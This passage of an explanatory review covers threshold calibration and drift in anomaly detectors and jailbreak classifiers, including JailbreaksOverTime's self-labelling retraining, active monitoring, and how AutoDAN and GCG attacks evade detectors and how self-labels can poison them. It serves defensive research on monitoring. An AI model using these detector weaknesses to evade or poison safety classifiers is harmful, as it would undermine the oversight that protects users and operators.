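| Exathlon app6 | −308 to 25 | −17 |
| Exathlon app8 | −408 to −90 | 0 |
| Exathlon app9 | −8,292 to −3,235 | 47 |
| Exathlon app10 | −175 to 0 | 49 |
| IBM, all server-error measurements | 0 | 0 |
| IBM, the same after compression | −14 to 0 | 0 |
| IBM, server-error counts only | 0 | 0 |

Fixed thresholds worked better on the simpler data. No detector scored below zero on any Microsoft series, and the highest score there was 63. Scores on the Numenta series ranged from −13 to 20.

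### Normal data that move away from the training data

To explain the contrast between app5 and app9, Islam and Miranskyy took one recording from each and averaged all its training readings to find their centre, μ_train. They then measured how far every reading x lay from that centre:

D = ‖x − μ_train‖

This distance does not depend on any detector. In the app5 recording, training and test distances stayed on the same scale, and the labelled faults stood out as short departures from a stable baseline. The GRU detector scored 94.8 on this recording. In the app9 recording, the test readings moved steadily further from the centre, even when nothing was wrong, so reconstruction error also rose outside the labelled faults. GRU raised alarms during real faults, but it raised so many false alarms that it scored −158.6. The paper presents the distances only as plots, and two recordings chosen for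 their contrast cannot show how common the pattern is.

Distance from the centre is probably only part of the explanation, because the long window also moves. If normal errors jump once and stay high, the alarms stop once enough of the new values enter the window. A perfectly steady climb also increases σ, so it cannot lift the recent mean by more than about 1.7 standard deviations, which is too little for most of the thresholds chosen for Exathlon. Repeated false alarms require errors that keep jumping, which an autoencoder working far outside its training data might well produce.

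### When the threshold is to blame for a bad score

A detector can rank its inputs well and still get a strongly negative score. Suppose a test contains 10 faults and 10,000 normal readings. Each fault caught adds one point, each false alarm subtracts a tenth of a point, and the total is scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100. In training, normal readings had errors between 1 and 2, and the operator set the threshold at 3. After drift, normal readings have errors between 5 and 6, while faults have errors of 10. Every fault still ranks above every normal reading, so AUROC is 1. But the old threshold flags everything, and the detector scores −9,900. With a threshold of 7 it would score 100, and with a threshold of 12 it would raise no alarms and score 0.

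Islam and Miranskyy interpret their negative scores as failures of calibration, not of detection. The app9 recording partly supports this, since GRU did respond to the real faults, but they report no AUROC or similar measure that would distinguish a bad threshold from a bad ranking. They also conclude that no single fixed threshold can work with any detector once the data have shifted as in app9. Their own table is evidence against this, since Isolation Forest, with a threshold chosen in the same way, scored 47 on app9 and 98 on app1. They say it avoided disaster mainly by raising no alarms, but a detector that raises no alarms scores 0. On these workloads, Isolation Forest's scoring was more robust to the drift than reconstruction error was.

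A score of exactly zero can mean that a detector correctly raised no alarms or that it missed every fault. Six of the benchmark's 29 test sets contained no faults, so raising no alarms was correct. On four others, including two versions of the IBM data, every detector missed every fault. On the compressed IBM data, TCN and Isolation Forest tied for the best result only because they raised no alarms, while the other three detectors raised false alarms.

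The IBM results come closest to real operations, and in them the threshold is probably not the main problem. Islam and Miranskyy plotted the distance from the centre of the training data for about 2,400 measurements of server errors and found it stable over time. Most labelled faults lay close to normal data, and the few extreme readings seldom coincided with a labelled fault, so a lower threshold would have flagged mostly harmless readings. Splitting the data by data centre did not help either. The labels come from incident tickets and similar records and cover broad stretches of time, so some readings labelled as faults may have been normal. Recalibration or a better quantile would not reveal these faults, and the same is true of the jailbreaks that an autoencoder reconstructs well.

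### How many normal samples a threshold needs

An operator who recalibrates after a change like the one in app9 needs fresh normal data to set the new threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculated how much data is required. The method uses order statistics, which are the calibration scores sorted by size, and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

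Let q be the true 99th percentile of normal scores, which the operator doesn't know. Any threshold at or above q keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. The safest threshold that the calibration data can supply is their largest score, and it is too low only if all n scores fall below q. Each independent score does so with probability 0.99, so all of them do with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

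0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The operator therefore needs at least 299 normal samples. With 150 samples, the chance that all of them fall below q is 22%, so even setting the threshold at the largest score gives only 78% confidence. Processing the same 150 scores differently cannot raise this to 95% unless the operator assumes something about the distribution's shape. The lowest false positive rate the operator can guarantee with 95% confidence from 150 samples is 1.98%.

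| Maximum false positive rate | Minimum normal samples | Samples per year if recalibrated weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,508 |
| 5% | 59 | 3,068 |
| 2% | 149 | 7,748 |
| 1% | 299 | 15,548 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 31,096 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 155,740 |

A threshold set from the minimum number of samples is also cautious, typically falling above the true 99th percentile. With the bell curves from the first section, the largest of 299 benign scores is typically about 1.57. At that threshold the detector misses 13% of jailbreaks, compared with 7% at the true 99th percentile. With 1,000 samples, the operator can use the fifth-largest score as the threshold, and the miss rate is typically about 10%.

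The conformal procedure described earlier needs only 99 samples for a rate of 1% because its guarantee is weaker than Deng's. Deng's guarantee applies to the threshold in use, while the conformal one applies to the average rate over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. A particular threshold set from 99 samples still has a 37% chance of giving a rate above 1%.

Deng used 150 calibration images and a target false positive rate of 10%, so the threshold could be set at the ninth-largest calibration score. On photographs of industrial parts, average false positive rates for nine combinations of detector and optical set-up were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On photographs of magnetic tiles, one of six runs reached 12.3%, which can happen because the guarantee has a 5% chance of failing. The share of defects caught was much less stable than AUROC, which measures how well the scores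 rank defective images above normal ones. Over three random splits of the normal images, one detector's AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by about 0.006, but the share of defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

### MVTec AD 2 and the end of the guarantee

Like the conformal guarantee, Deng's guarantee no longer holds when the data drift. Deng cites MVTec AD 2 as an example of static thresholds failing when imaging conditions change.

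*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of object. One hidden test set uses the same lighting as the training images. Another shows the same scenes under a random mix of familiar and unfamiliar lighting, so any difference in results comes from the lighting. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports pixel-level F1 scores for detectors with a set threshold. Under mixed lighting, MSFlow's score fell from 21.8 to 9.0 and EfficientAD's from 15.4 to 8.0. The score of the winner of a competition on the dataset fell only from 53.8 to 51.4. Many entrants had trained on artificially altered copies of the normal images, which made their detectors less sensitive to lighting from the start.

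A bad threshold explains only part of these losses. *SuperAD* (2025), which describes one of the competition entries, reports that MSFlow also lost 51.1% on AU-PRO, a threshold-free measure of how well the scores locate defective regions. Pooling images from different lighting conditions makes such a loss look worse, because normal pixels in one condition may outscore defects in another. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) avoids this problem for another detector by evaluating each condition separately. Two versions of that detector lost 0.2 to 6.7 points of image-level AUROC under the three most common lighting changes. These figures are rough, because each comparison had only 4 to 12 normal images, but they suggest a separate threshold for each condition could recover much of the loss.

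Repairing a detector's ranking can take far fewer images than guaranteeing its false positive rate. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, studied detectors that compare each image with stored normal examples, using a different set of photographs with changed imaging conditions. Without changing the network that extracts image features, they added 16 normal images from the new conditions to the stored examples. This recovered at least 93% of the lost AUROC for the median condition, and four images recovered much of it. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, used eight normal images from each new batch to estimate which feature differences were harmless, then removed those differences before scoring. On MVTec AD 2, this raised the AUROC of the detector PatchCore from 68.7% to 83.6%. Neither method guarantees a false positive rate. The operator still needs a new threshold for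 the changed scores and, to guarantee a rate of 1%, another 299 images.

### What frequent recalibration costs

A factory would need almost 9,600 normal images to guarantee 1% for each of the eight objects in MVTec AD 2 under each of four lighting conditions, and the dataset has only about 8,000 images. Deng recommends recalibrating after a change of camera, lighting, tools, material or process, or when monitoring shows that normal scores have moved, but gives no fixed interval. This saves images, but after each change the factory has no valid guarantee until the new one is ready.

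The need for independent samples can make the calibration period long. Images from one production batch resemble each other, so Deng advises treating the batch as the unit, and calibration could then require 299 batches. A cloud system that takes a reading every five minutes collects 299 readings in about 25 hours, but neighbouring readings are nearly identical. If only one reading a day counted as independent, calibration would take almost ten months. That is longer than the period the whole IBM dataset covers, and the system would probably have changed again by then.

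A busy chatbot can calibrate on whole past weeks of traffic, but checking that the calibration prompts are benign takes time. At one minute per prompt, a reviewer needs about five hours for 299 prompts and 50 hours for the 2,995 that a 0.1% rate requires. Skipping the check is risky when the threshold is the largest calibration score. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, a random sample of 299 has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 2,995 has a 95% chance. In the worked example, one typical jailbreak in the sample would raise the threshold to 1.9, and the detector would then miss half of all jailbreaks.

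Even a perfectly checked sample leaves a 5% chance that the new threshold gives a rate above the target. An operator who recalibrated weekly with the minimum sample should expect this two or three times a year. Larger samples would make it rarer but require more checking. A higher confidence level would also make it rarer, but the detector would miss more attacks.

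## Ten months of jailbreak prompts: a fixed detector against weekly retraining

Retraining a jailbreak detector every week would be expensive if people had to label every prompt it saw. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Julien Piet and colleagues tested whether the detector could supply the labels itself. They sorted jailbreaks and benign prompts from 2023 by date, trained a detector on the first month, and compared leaving it unchanged with retraining it weekly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks. The retrained one caught 99.7%, whether the new labels came from people or from the detector's previous version.

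Piet and colleagues' detector is a supervised classifier, made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts labelled benign or jailbreak. The score is the model's confidence that a prompt is a jailbreak. An operator still has to choose a threshold for that score, and drift can still make the threshold wrong. The main difference from an autoencoder is that an update can train the classifier on the jailbreaks it catches, while an autoencoder trained on benign prompts alone can only leave them out. Jailbreaks that either detector misses end up in the benign training data.

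### Building a dated stream of prompts

Few public collections of jailbreaks record when people used them, so Piet and colleagues simulated part of the record. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and the Internet Archive kept 188 snapshots of it from February 26 to December 27, 2023. Each jailbreak on the site contains an exploit, which is wording meant to get past a model's safety training. Most also have a gap for a payload, the harmful request. The researchers dropped exploits that needed several turns of conversation or had no gap, which left 76.

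They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws, on average, imitate a novice, who tends to find whatever is popular. The rest imitate an experienced user, who follows what is currently gaining attention. If vᵢ is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for exploit i, the probabilities are

novice: P(i) = max(vᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(vₖ, 0)

experienced: P(i) = max(dvᵢ/dt, 0) / Σₖ max(dvₖ/dt, 0)

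Suppose three exploits have 100, 60 and 40 net votes and are gaining 0, 1 and 9 votes a day. The novice picks the third 20% of the time and the experienced user picks it 90%, so it makes up 55% of the draws. An exploit enters the pool only on the day its vote count peaks, which the researchers treat as the day it went viral.

This procedure produced about 3,000 jailbreaks. Another 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated posts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. About two thirds of the 2,674 distinct prompts that JailbreakHub labeled as jailbreaks were something else, such as explicit stories, harmful requests with no exploit, or harmless text. The researchers removed these by searching for keywords and reading many of the prompts.

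The 19,650 benign prompts came from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a chatbot. To find jailbreaks in the log, the researchers ran the prompts through the language model Mistral and read the 1,200 whose responses a moderation filter flagged, which turned up 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed against Mistral would have stayed in the benign set.

Some features of this stream make it steadier than real traffic. The 3,000 simulated attacks use 74 of the 76 exploits about 40 times each, so an exploit will recur many times after a detector has learned it. The researchers assigned nearly all payloads at random from one fixed pool of harmful requests, so this part of the attack does not drift. Jailbreaks also make up a sixth of the data, a much larger share than a public chatbot is likely to receive.

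### What retraining gained

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector slowly got worse, missing 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%. In the last month, the self-labelled detector still missed only 0.3%, even when the researchers retrained it monthly instead of weekly.

At these rates, the fixed detector would miss 42 of the 1,000 attacks in the earlier stream, and the retrained one would miss 3. Both would raise 1,000 false alarms on the million benign prompts, so about half of each detector's alarms would be real attacks.

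Piet and colleagues repeated the main comparison ten times with different random seeds. The fixed detector's result had a margin of ±2 percentage points, while the retrained detectors' margins were below 0.1. The gain from retraining is well beyond these margins. The difference between the fixed detector's 95.8% overall and its 94.5% in the last month is within the fixed detector's margin, and the last-month figure comes from a single run.

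These results depend on a small number of benign prompts. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% on 19,650 benign prompts allows about 20 false alarms, or about two in the last month if the prompts are spread evenly over the ten months. Under the method Deng used for industrial images, an operator would need 2,995 benign prompts to guarantee that rate, which is more than a month of this stream contains.

The comparison also assumes that the threshold gives the stated false positive rate on the test prompts, which an operator cannot count on. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-2, using 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions, but it flagged 19.8% of benign prompts from real users. The 95.8% figure therefore measures how well an ageing model still ranks prompts, but not how many jailbreaks it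 would catch if its threshold were left unchanged.

### How a detector follows slow drift with its own labels

The self-labelling loop in *JailbreaksOverTime* has four steps:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train a classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels every prompt that arrives in the following week as benign or jailbreak.
3. Those prompts join the training set with the classifier's labels, as if people had checked them.
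4. The researchers train a new classifier on everything collected so far. It takes over for the next week, and the loop returns to step 2.

In the comparison with human labels, people correct the labels at step 3 and everything else stays the same.

A classifier can learn from its own answers. Suppose it relies on a single feature. Benign prompts have values between 0 and 1, jailbreaks have values between 3 and 4, and training puts the boundary halfway between the groups, at 2. The jailbreak values then fall by 0.3 a week. In the first week they lie between 2.7 and 3.7, so the classifier labels all of them correctly, and retraining on those labels moves the boundary to 1.85. After four weeks the boundary is at 1.4. In the fifth week the jailbreaks lie between 1.5 and 2.5, so the retrained classifier catches all of them, while the original boundary would miss half.

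Now suppose the jailbreaks make the same shift in a single week. The original classifier labels half of them benign, and the values of that half extend up to the boundary at 2. Retraining on those labels leaves the boundary at 2, no matter how often the operator repeats it.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this argument for linear classifiers. Let γ be the margin, the distance that training tries to keep between the boundary and the data, and suppose that no input moves further than ρ between rounds, where ρ is smaller than γ. Then

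new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ/γ) · old loss + α* + sampling error

where the loss penalises inputs that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and α* is the lowest loss any such classifier could reach on the new data. If the classes are perfectly separable, the first classifier has no loss and data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero throughout.

Unless the initial loss is zero, the guarantee soon becomes useless, because the bound at least doubles with each round and nine months of weekly retraining is about 39 rounds. Kumar and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss itself doubles every two rounds. At that pace, an initial loss of 0.2% would reach 50% in about 16 weeks. The theory explains how self-labelling can work but doesn't guarantee that it will keep working for most of a year.

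In their experiments, a classifier trained to identify the sex of high-school seniors from photographs taken between 1905 and 1935 was 98% accurate on other pictures from those years and 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the later pictures raised accuracy only to 77%. Retraining it this way in steps through the intervening years raised accuracy to 84%, still far below the original 98%.

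In this theory, drift is gradual only if each new input lies close to earlier inputs of the same class. When Kumar and colleagues instead mixed in a growing share of examples from the final period, gradual self-labelling did not help. New jailbreaks arrive in roughly that way, as an exploit appears and its share of the traffic grows. Slow growth alone therefore can't explain the success of self-labelling in *JailbreaksOverTime*.

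A more likely explanation is that most new exploits resembled old ones. Even the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, so nearly all the self-labels were correct from the start. Repeated use of the same exploits probably also helped. If a detector catches 30 of the 40 prompts built on a new exploit, most of its labels for that exploit are right, and retraining can shift the boundary so that the detector catches the other ten too.

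### Where self-labelling stops working

Piet and colleagues varied the model, the initial data, how often they retrained and which examples they used for retraining. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. A dash means they didn't report this figure.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Human labels | Self-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
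| One week of initial labels, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained monthly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| One month, retrained weekly on the most uncertain half | 98.0% | – | 97.8% |
| One month, retrained weekly on the most uncertain tenth | 98.0% | – | 96.8% |
| TinyLlama, a smaller model, one month, weekly | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
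| Frozen Llama model with a trained final layer, one month, weekly | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Every row except the first comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little. Most of the differences between human labels and self-labels are larger than that.

Self-labelling depended heavily on the amount of initial data. A detector that started with one week of labels could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1% by self-labelling. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for a fixed detector and 99.8% for one retrained with human labels. One week of the stream contains only about 70 of the simulated jailbreaks, which cover a narrow range of exploits, and self-labelling passes the first version's errors on to every later version.

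Retraining less often did the most harm when the detector started with few labels. With one week of initial labels and a false positive rate of 0.3%, retraining monthly caught 95.6% of jailbreaks and retraining every two months caught 95.5%, no better than not retraining at all. With a month of initial labels, monthly retraining matched weekly retraining in the last month. These results suggest that an operator with a small labelling budget should spend it on a good first training set before worrying about how often to retrain. When retraining used human labels, the interval made almost no difference.

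The uncertain-only experiment was meant to save computation by retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, which eliminated the gain from retraining. Concentrating on uncertain examples is common practice when people supply the labels, since these examples are the most likely to come from new kinds of prompt. In a self-labelling loop, however, they are also the ones the detector is most likely to have labelled wrongly. Piet and colleagues conclude that the confident examples are needed to prevent poisoning.

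Wrong labels may be only part of the explanation. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt classifier that the security company Sangfor retrains for each new threat, using examples that language models write and check. In one test they kept only the examples that the deployed version got wrong or was unsure about. F1 fell to 90.1 for requests that facilitate gambling and 89.4 for role-play jailbreaks, compared with 98.6 and 98.4 when they also kept some easy examples. The classifier being retrained did not produce the labels in this experiment, so easy examples seem to be useful in themselves, probably because they preserve what the model already does well.

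The frozen model gave the most puzzling result. Training only a final layer on top of an unchanged language model takes little compute, and with human labels it gave the highest detection rate in the table, so the model's representation of prompts contained the information the detector needed. With self-labels, it did slightly worse than no retraining at all. Kumar and colleagues offer a possible reason. A classifier's predictions already match the labels it generated, so training on them need not move its boundary unless regularisation, a limit on the size of its weights, pushes the boundary towards a wider margin. When they removed regularisation from the photograph experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. A final layer trained on fixed features might get stuck in the same way, while fine-tuning the whole model lets the features change. That would explain the lack of improvement, and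 the decline of 0.8 points could be chance.

### Attacks unlike those in the training data

People wrote all the jailbreaks in the ten-month stream. Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two methods that automatically search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They generated 32 pieces of attack text with AutoDAN and 24 with GCG, and combined each with 50 harmful requests. Harmful responses resulted from 77% of the AutoDAN prompts and 74% of the GCG prompts. Of the prompts that produced harmful responses, the detector caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

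The detector apparently depends mainly on the wording of the exploit, which is the part of the prompt that drifts. It missed most of the AutoDAN and GCG prompts, even though they contain harmful requests too. This eases the concern that it scored well on the benchmark by recognising harmful requests, which come from a fixed pool, and ignoring the exploits.

The researchers did not retrain the detector on these attacks. If they had retrained it on its own labels, about nine in ten of the new prompts would have entered the training set marked benign, and the next version would probably have been even less likely to flag them. This is the same kind of sudden jump as in the earlier example, but it is more damaging because most of the new attacks fall on the benign side of the boundary.

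Retraining on other attacks doesn't reliably close such a gap either. Before any update, the Sangfor classifier had an F1 score of 58.0 on jailbreaks disguised as mathematical notation. Five rounds of retraining on other threats raised the score only to 68.7. It rose to 97.0 after the sixth round, which included examples of the technique. Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past the deployed classifier, so its low starting scores are weak evidence of how it handled ordinary attacks.

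### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues designed a second detector, called active monitoring, for attacks of this kind. It checks whether a prompt works as a jailbreak, regardless of whether it looks like earlier ones. A universal jailbreak should make a model answer many different harmful requests, however it is worded.

After the protected model responds, a moderation filter checks the response for harmful content. For most prompts, the check ends there. If the filter flags the response, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tries to separate the prompt into a reusable template and a payload, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to Mistral. Each request concerns a different type of harm, and Mistral normally refuses all ten. The system raises an alarm if the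 ten responses contain at least five different types of harm.

Counting types of harm instead of harmful responses prevents the common mistake of treating a prompt that repeatedly produces the same harm as a universal jailbreak. A long violent story, for example, may lead the model to continue the story whatever request the system inserts. All ten responses would then be harmful, but the count would be one because they would all be violent. A working universal jailbreak would produce a different type of harm each time.

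On the ten-month stream, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts because it ignores attempts that fail. On the unfamiliar attacks, it caught 51% of the harmful AutoDAN cases and 79% of the harmful GCG cases. Many of the misses on these attacks happened because GPT-4o-mini could not separate the template from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

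Active monitoring's performance also stayed constant over the ten months, because it does not depend on what jailbreaks looked like in the first month. It relies on the moderation filter and on Mistral. A jailbreak tailored to the protected model might fail on Mistral, in which case active monitoring would miss it. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they stop working when the system replaces the payload.

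The moderation filter's sensitivity to particular words caused some of the false alarms, including one on a request to summarise a study of parents' awareness of child abuse and another on a request to shorten the online profile of a self-described "amateur shark wrestler". In the stream of a million benign prompts, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms, or about 167 hours of work for a reviewer who spends a minute on each. Piet and colleagues therefore recommend using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for analysts, and doubt that its labels are accurate enough to retrain a classifier automatically.

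Of the jailbreaks that the retrained classifier missed, 57% had produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. If an alarm from either system counted as a detection, the two together would catch 99.9% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The classifier alone catches 99.8% at a rate of 1%, so on familiar attacks active monitoring adds very little for the extra resources it uses.

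*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for new attack methods without running any prompt twice. For each prompt, it compares the protected model's activations with those for every known attack method and computes a conformal p-value for each method. It then averages the evidence against each method over a window of the last ten prompts, and raises an alarm when even the best-fitting method has fitted badly for three steps in a row. An attacker who switches from one known method to another can set off a false alarm while the window contains both, because a single method has to fit the whole window. This risk is short-lived, since each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts.

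This detector recognised 45.8% of new attack methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream recognised 64.8%. Adding either one to an existing jailbreak detector stopped a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would have succeeded. Part of the improvement comes from simply sending every later prompt in the stream for stricter review after an alarm. Qian and colleagues also assume a stream made up of attacks. In ordinary traffic, a new kind of jailbreak would be scattered among thousands of benign prompts, and an operator would first have to separate the two, which the original detector is failing to do. If that problem can be solved, the operator could use such an alarm to decide when to stop trusting self-labels.

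### Poisoning without an attacker

Piet and colleagues write that self-training "does not lead to model poisoning" because the drift is slow. They use "poisoning" to mean that the detector's own mistakes corrupt its later versions. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) call this self-poisoning in *ADAPT*, a study of malware detectors, and it can happen without an attacker. Piet and colleagues found no sign of it when they started with a full month of labels and retained all the data, but their experiments with less data suggest that it can begin quite easily.

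The result covers only natural drift. In the threat model, attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, and they use general-purpose jailbreaks that are written by people and sent in a single message. Someone who knew that the detector trained on its own labels could deliberately poison its training data by sending prompts chosen to mislead it, but Piet and colleagues did not test this.

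Even without such an attacker, the proportion of jailbreaks in the data may have made self-labelling look safer than it is. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself using its own labels, also appeared to work at first. Alam and colleagues recount that when a later study corrected the unrealistic ratio of benign to malicious apps in the test data, the detector's performance fell suddenly and severely through self-poisoning.

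Suppose the detector labels prompts for its own retraining, using the threshold that gives 0.1% false positives. Over the whole benchmark, it would label about 3,900 real jailbreaks and 20 benign prompts as jailbreaks, so about 0.5% of those labels would be wrong. In a stream of a million benign prompts and 1,000 jailbreaks, it would correctly label 997 jailbreaks but also label 1,000 benign prompts as jailbreaks. Half of the attack examples for the next version would then be benign. At a 1% false positive rate, ten out of eleven would be. Training on these labels could teach the detector to flag more and more prompts of the same harmless kinds.

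Piet and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with rarer jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether this would happen in practice. The later studies do not settle the question either. Qian and colleagues test for new attack methods but do not retrain on self-labels. The "temporal" test in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) inserts jailbreaks at a chosen point instead of ordering them by date.

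Self-labelling also cannot adapt to a change in the rules. *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that the correct label for a given prompt stays the same, which excludes concept drift in the strict sense given earlier. An operator who decides to prohibit a new category of request has to supply new labels for it. The Sangfor classifier initially caught only 42.6% of requests that facilitate gambling, so a self-labelling loop would have marked most of them benign. Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat before retraining begins, which takes about two hours per round. Ming and colleagues kept this step partly to make the system "hard to poison".

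An operator who uses self-labels could have people check only the prompts that the detector marks as jailbreaks. In the stream with one attack per thousand benign prompts, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would mark about 2,000 prompts per million, which would take some 33 hours to read at a minute each. This check would remove the benign prompts from the attack examples, but the jailbreaks that the detector had missed would remain in the training data, labelled as benign. Finding those would require a method that doesn't rely on the detector's output, such as active monitoring.

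## Retraining when drift is detected: malware, phishing and language-model guardrails

Weekly retraining takes as much work when the data haven't changed as when they have. An operator could instead monitor the incoming data and retrain only when they change. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) compared this policy with a fixed model and with retraining every period, on the same dated malware samples. Retraining only when drift was detected required 39% fewer models than periodic retraining, and average accuracy was less than 1% lower. Both retraining policies did far better than the fixed model.

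### Three policies on the same malware

The malware came from KronoDroid, a collection of malicious Android apps labelled by date. Mishra and Stamp took five large families of related apps, sorted the apps in each family by date and split them into batches of 50. Their classifiers had to tell apps of one family from apps of another, so the results measure how malware families change, but not how often a detector would flag a harmless app.

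The signal for retraining comes from clustering, which groups similar apps together without using labels. For each app, let a be its average distance to the other apps in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the apps in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette coefficient of the app is

S = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An app with a = 2 and b = 8 has a coefficient of 0.75, so it fits its cluster well. A value near 0 means the app lies between two clusters. Mishra and Stamp pooled each pair of consecutive batches, clustered the 100 apps and averaged their coefficients. They retrained whenever this average differed by more than 0.05 from the average for the previous pair.

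The rule reacts to changes in how well the clusters separate, which isn't quite the same as drift. Suppose a family changes abruptly between its third and fourth batches. Pooling those two batches gives two distinct groups, so the average coefficient might jump from 0.3 to 0.6 and trigger retraining. If the fifth batch resembles the fourth, the average falls back to 0.3 and triggers a second retraining, although the family hasn't changed again. Under steady drift, where each batch differs from the last by the same amount, the coefficient may hardly move, and the model could go out of date without being retrained.

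Across the five families, periodic retraining needed 423 models and triggered retraining needed 256. The reduction ranged from 31% for the Malap family to 49% for Boxer. For Boxer, the average loss of accuracy was under 0.5%, excluding a neural network that did poorly under every policy, probably because it had too few training examples.

Mishra and Stamp conclude from the small loss of accuracy that their signal detects drift. That doesn't quite follow, because their rule triggered retraining for about three batches in every five. A fixed schedule that retrained equally often, regardless of the data, might have done nearly as well, and they did not test one.

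The test also favours frequent retraining. Each new model was trained on half of a batch and tested on the other half, rather than on later data. In the ten-month jailbreak experiment, by contrast, each retrained detector was tested on the following week's prompts. All five families begin on February 29, 2008, months before the first Android phone went on sale, so the earliest dates are probably a default value. The fixed model was trained on the batch that begins with that date.

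For an operator, the main limitation is that the clustering used only apps already known to belong to the family under study. Someone has to identify each new app's family before the signal can be computed, so the method reduces the number of training runs but not the amount of labeling, which is usually more expensive.

### Expected and maximum drift in phishing links

Phishing links change quickly as well. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, measured drift for each link and compared it with two limits. Drift below the lower limit has no effect, drift between the limits counts towards a decision to retrain, and drift above the upper limit reverses the classifier's verdict on the link.

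To measure a link's drift, the framework divides the link's average distance from known phishing links by its average distance from known benign ones, so benign links have high ratios. It then adjusts the ratio for the classifier's confidence and takes the logarithm. The drift is the difference between this value and the average value for correctly classified training links in the link's predicted class.

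Suppose the adjusted values average −0.4 for phishing links and 0.8 for benign ones. The maximum drift is half the distance between the averages, or 0.6, because a link beyond that point is closer to the opposite class. The expected drift comes from a calibration set whose data differ from the training data, and shows how far links normally move between collections. In this example it is 0.3. If the classifier labels a link as phishing and its value is −0.2, its drift is 0.2, and the framework takes no action. At a value of 0.1 the drift is 0.5, so the framework records the link as abnormal. At 0.5 the drift is 0.9, so the framework relabels the link as benign.

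The framework triggers retraining after z abnormal links, where the operator chooses z. Fernando and Komninos describe this rule but did not test it. A count with no time limit would eventually trigger retraining even if nothing changed. For example, if z is 500 and 1% of links are abnormal without drift, retraining happens every 50,000 links, or every 10,000 if drift raises the share to 5%. The rule therefore amounts to periodic retraining with an interval that shortens under drift.

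They did test the relabelling. They collected about 10,000 links from each of four datasets spanning 2016 to 2024, trained classifiers on older links and tested them on newer ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 86.3% of phishing links when trained and tested on 2016 data. The same model caught only 56.2% of phishing links from 2019. The table shows how random forests trained on links from different years did on the 2024 links.

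| Training data | Caught, classifier alone | False positives, alone | Caught, with drift limits | False positives, with drift limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 74.1% | 10.3% |
| 2019 | 68.1% | 19.7% | 78.6% | 16.4% |
| 2021 | 68.9% | 19.7% | 81.4% | 18.2% |

Adding drift limits to the 2016 model helped more than replacing it with the 2021 model. With the limits in place, the 2021 model had a higher detection rate than the 2016 model, but its false positive rate was also higher (18.2% against 10.3%), so it is not clear that it was better. The comparison slightly favours the framework over the classifiers alone, because the framework also learned from the labelled calibration set. The links from different years also come from different collections, so some of the apparent drift may reflect who gathered them. The 2016 model's false positive rate rose from 21.4% on links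 from 2019 to 33.4% on links from 2021, then fell to 19.3% on links from 2024, which ageing alone would not explain.

Using the calibration set reduced the number of links marked abnormal by about 45%. Fernando and Komninos count this as a success because it would lengthen the time between retrainings. But the delay could be harmful if the classifier misclassified many of the links that were no longer marked abnormal.

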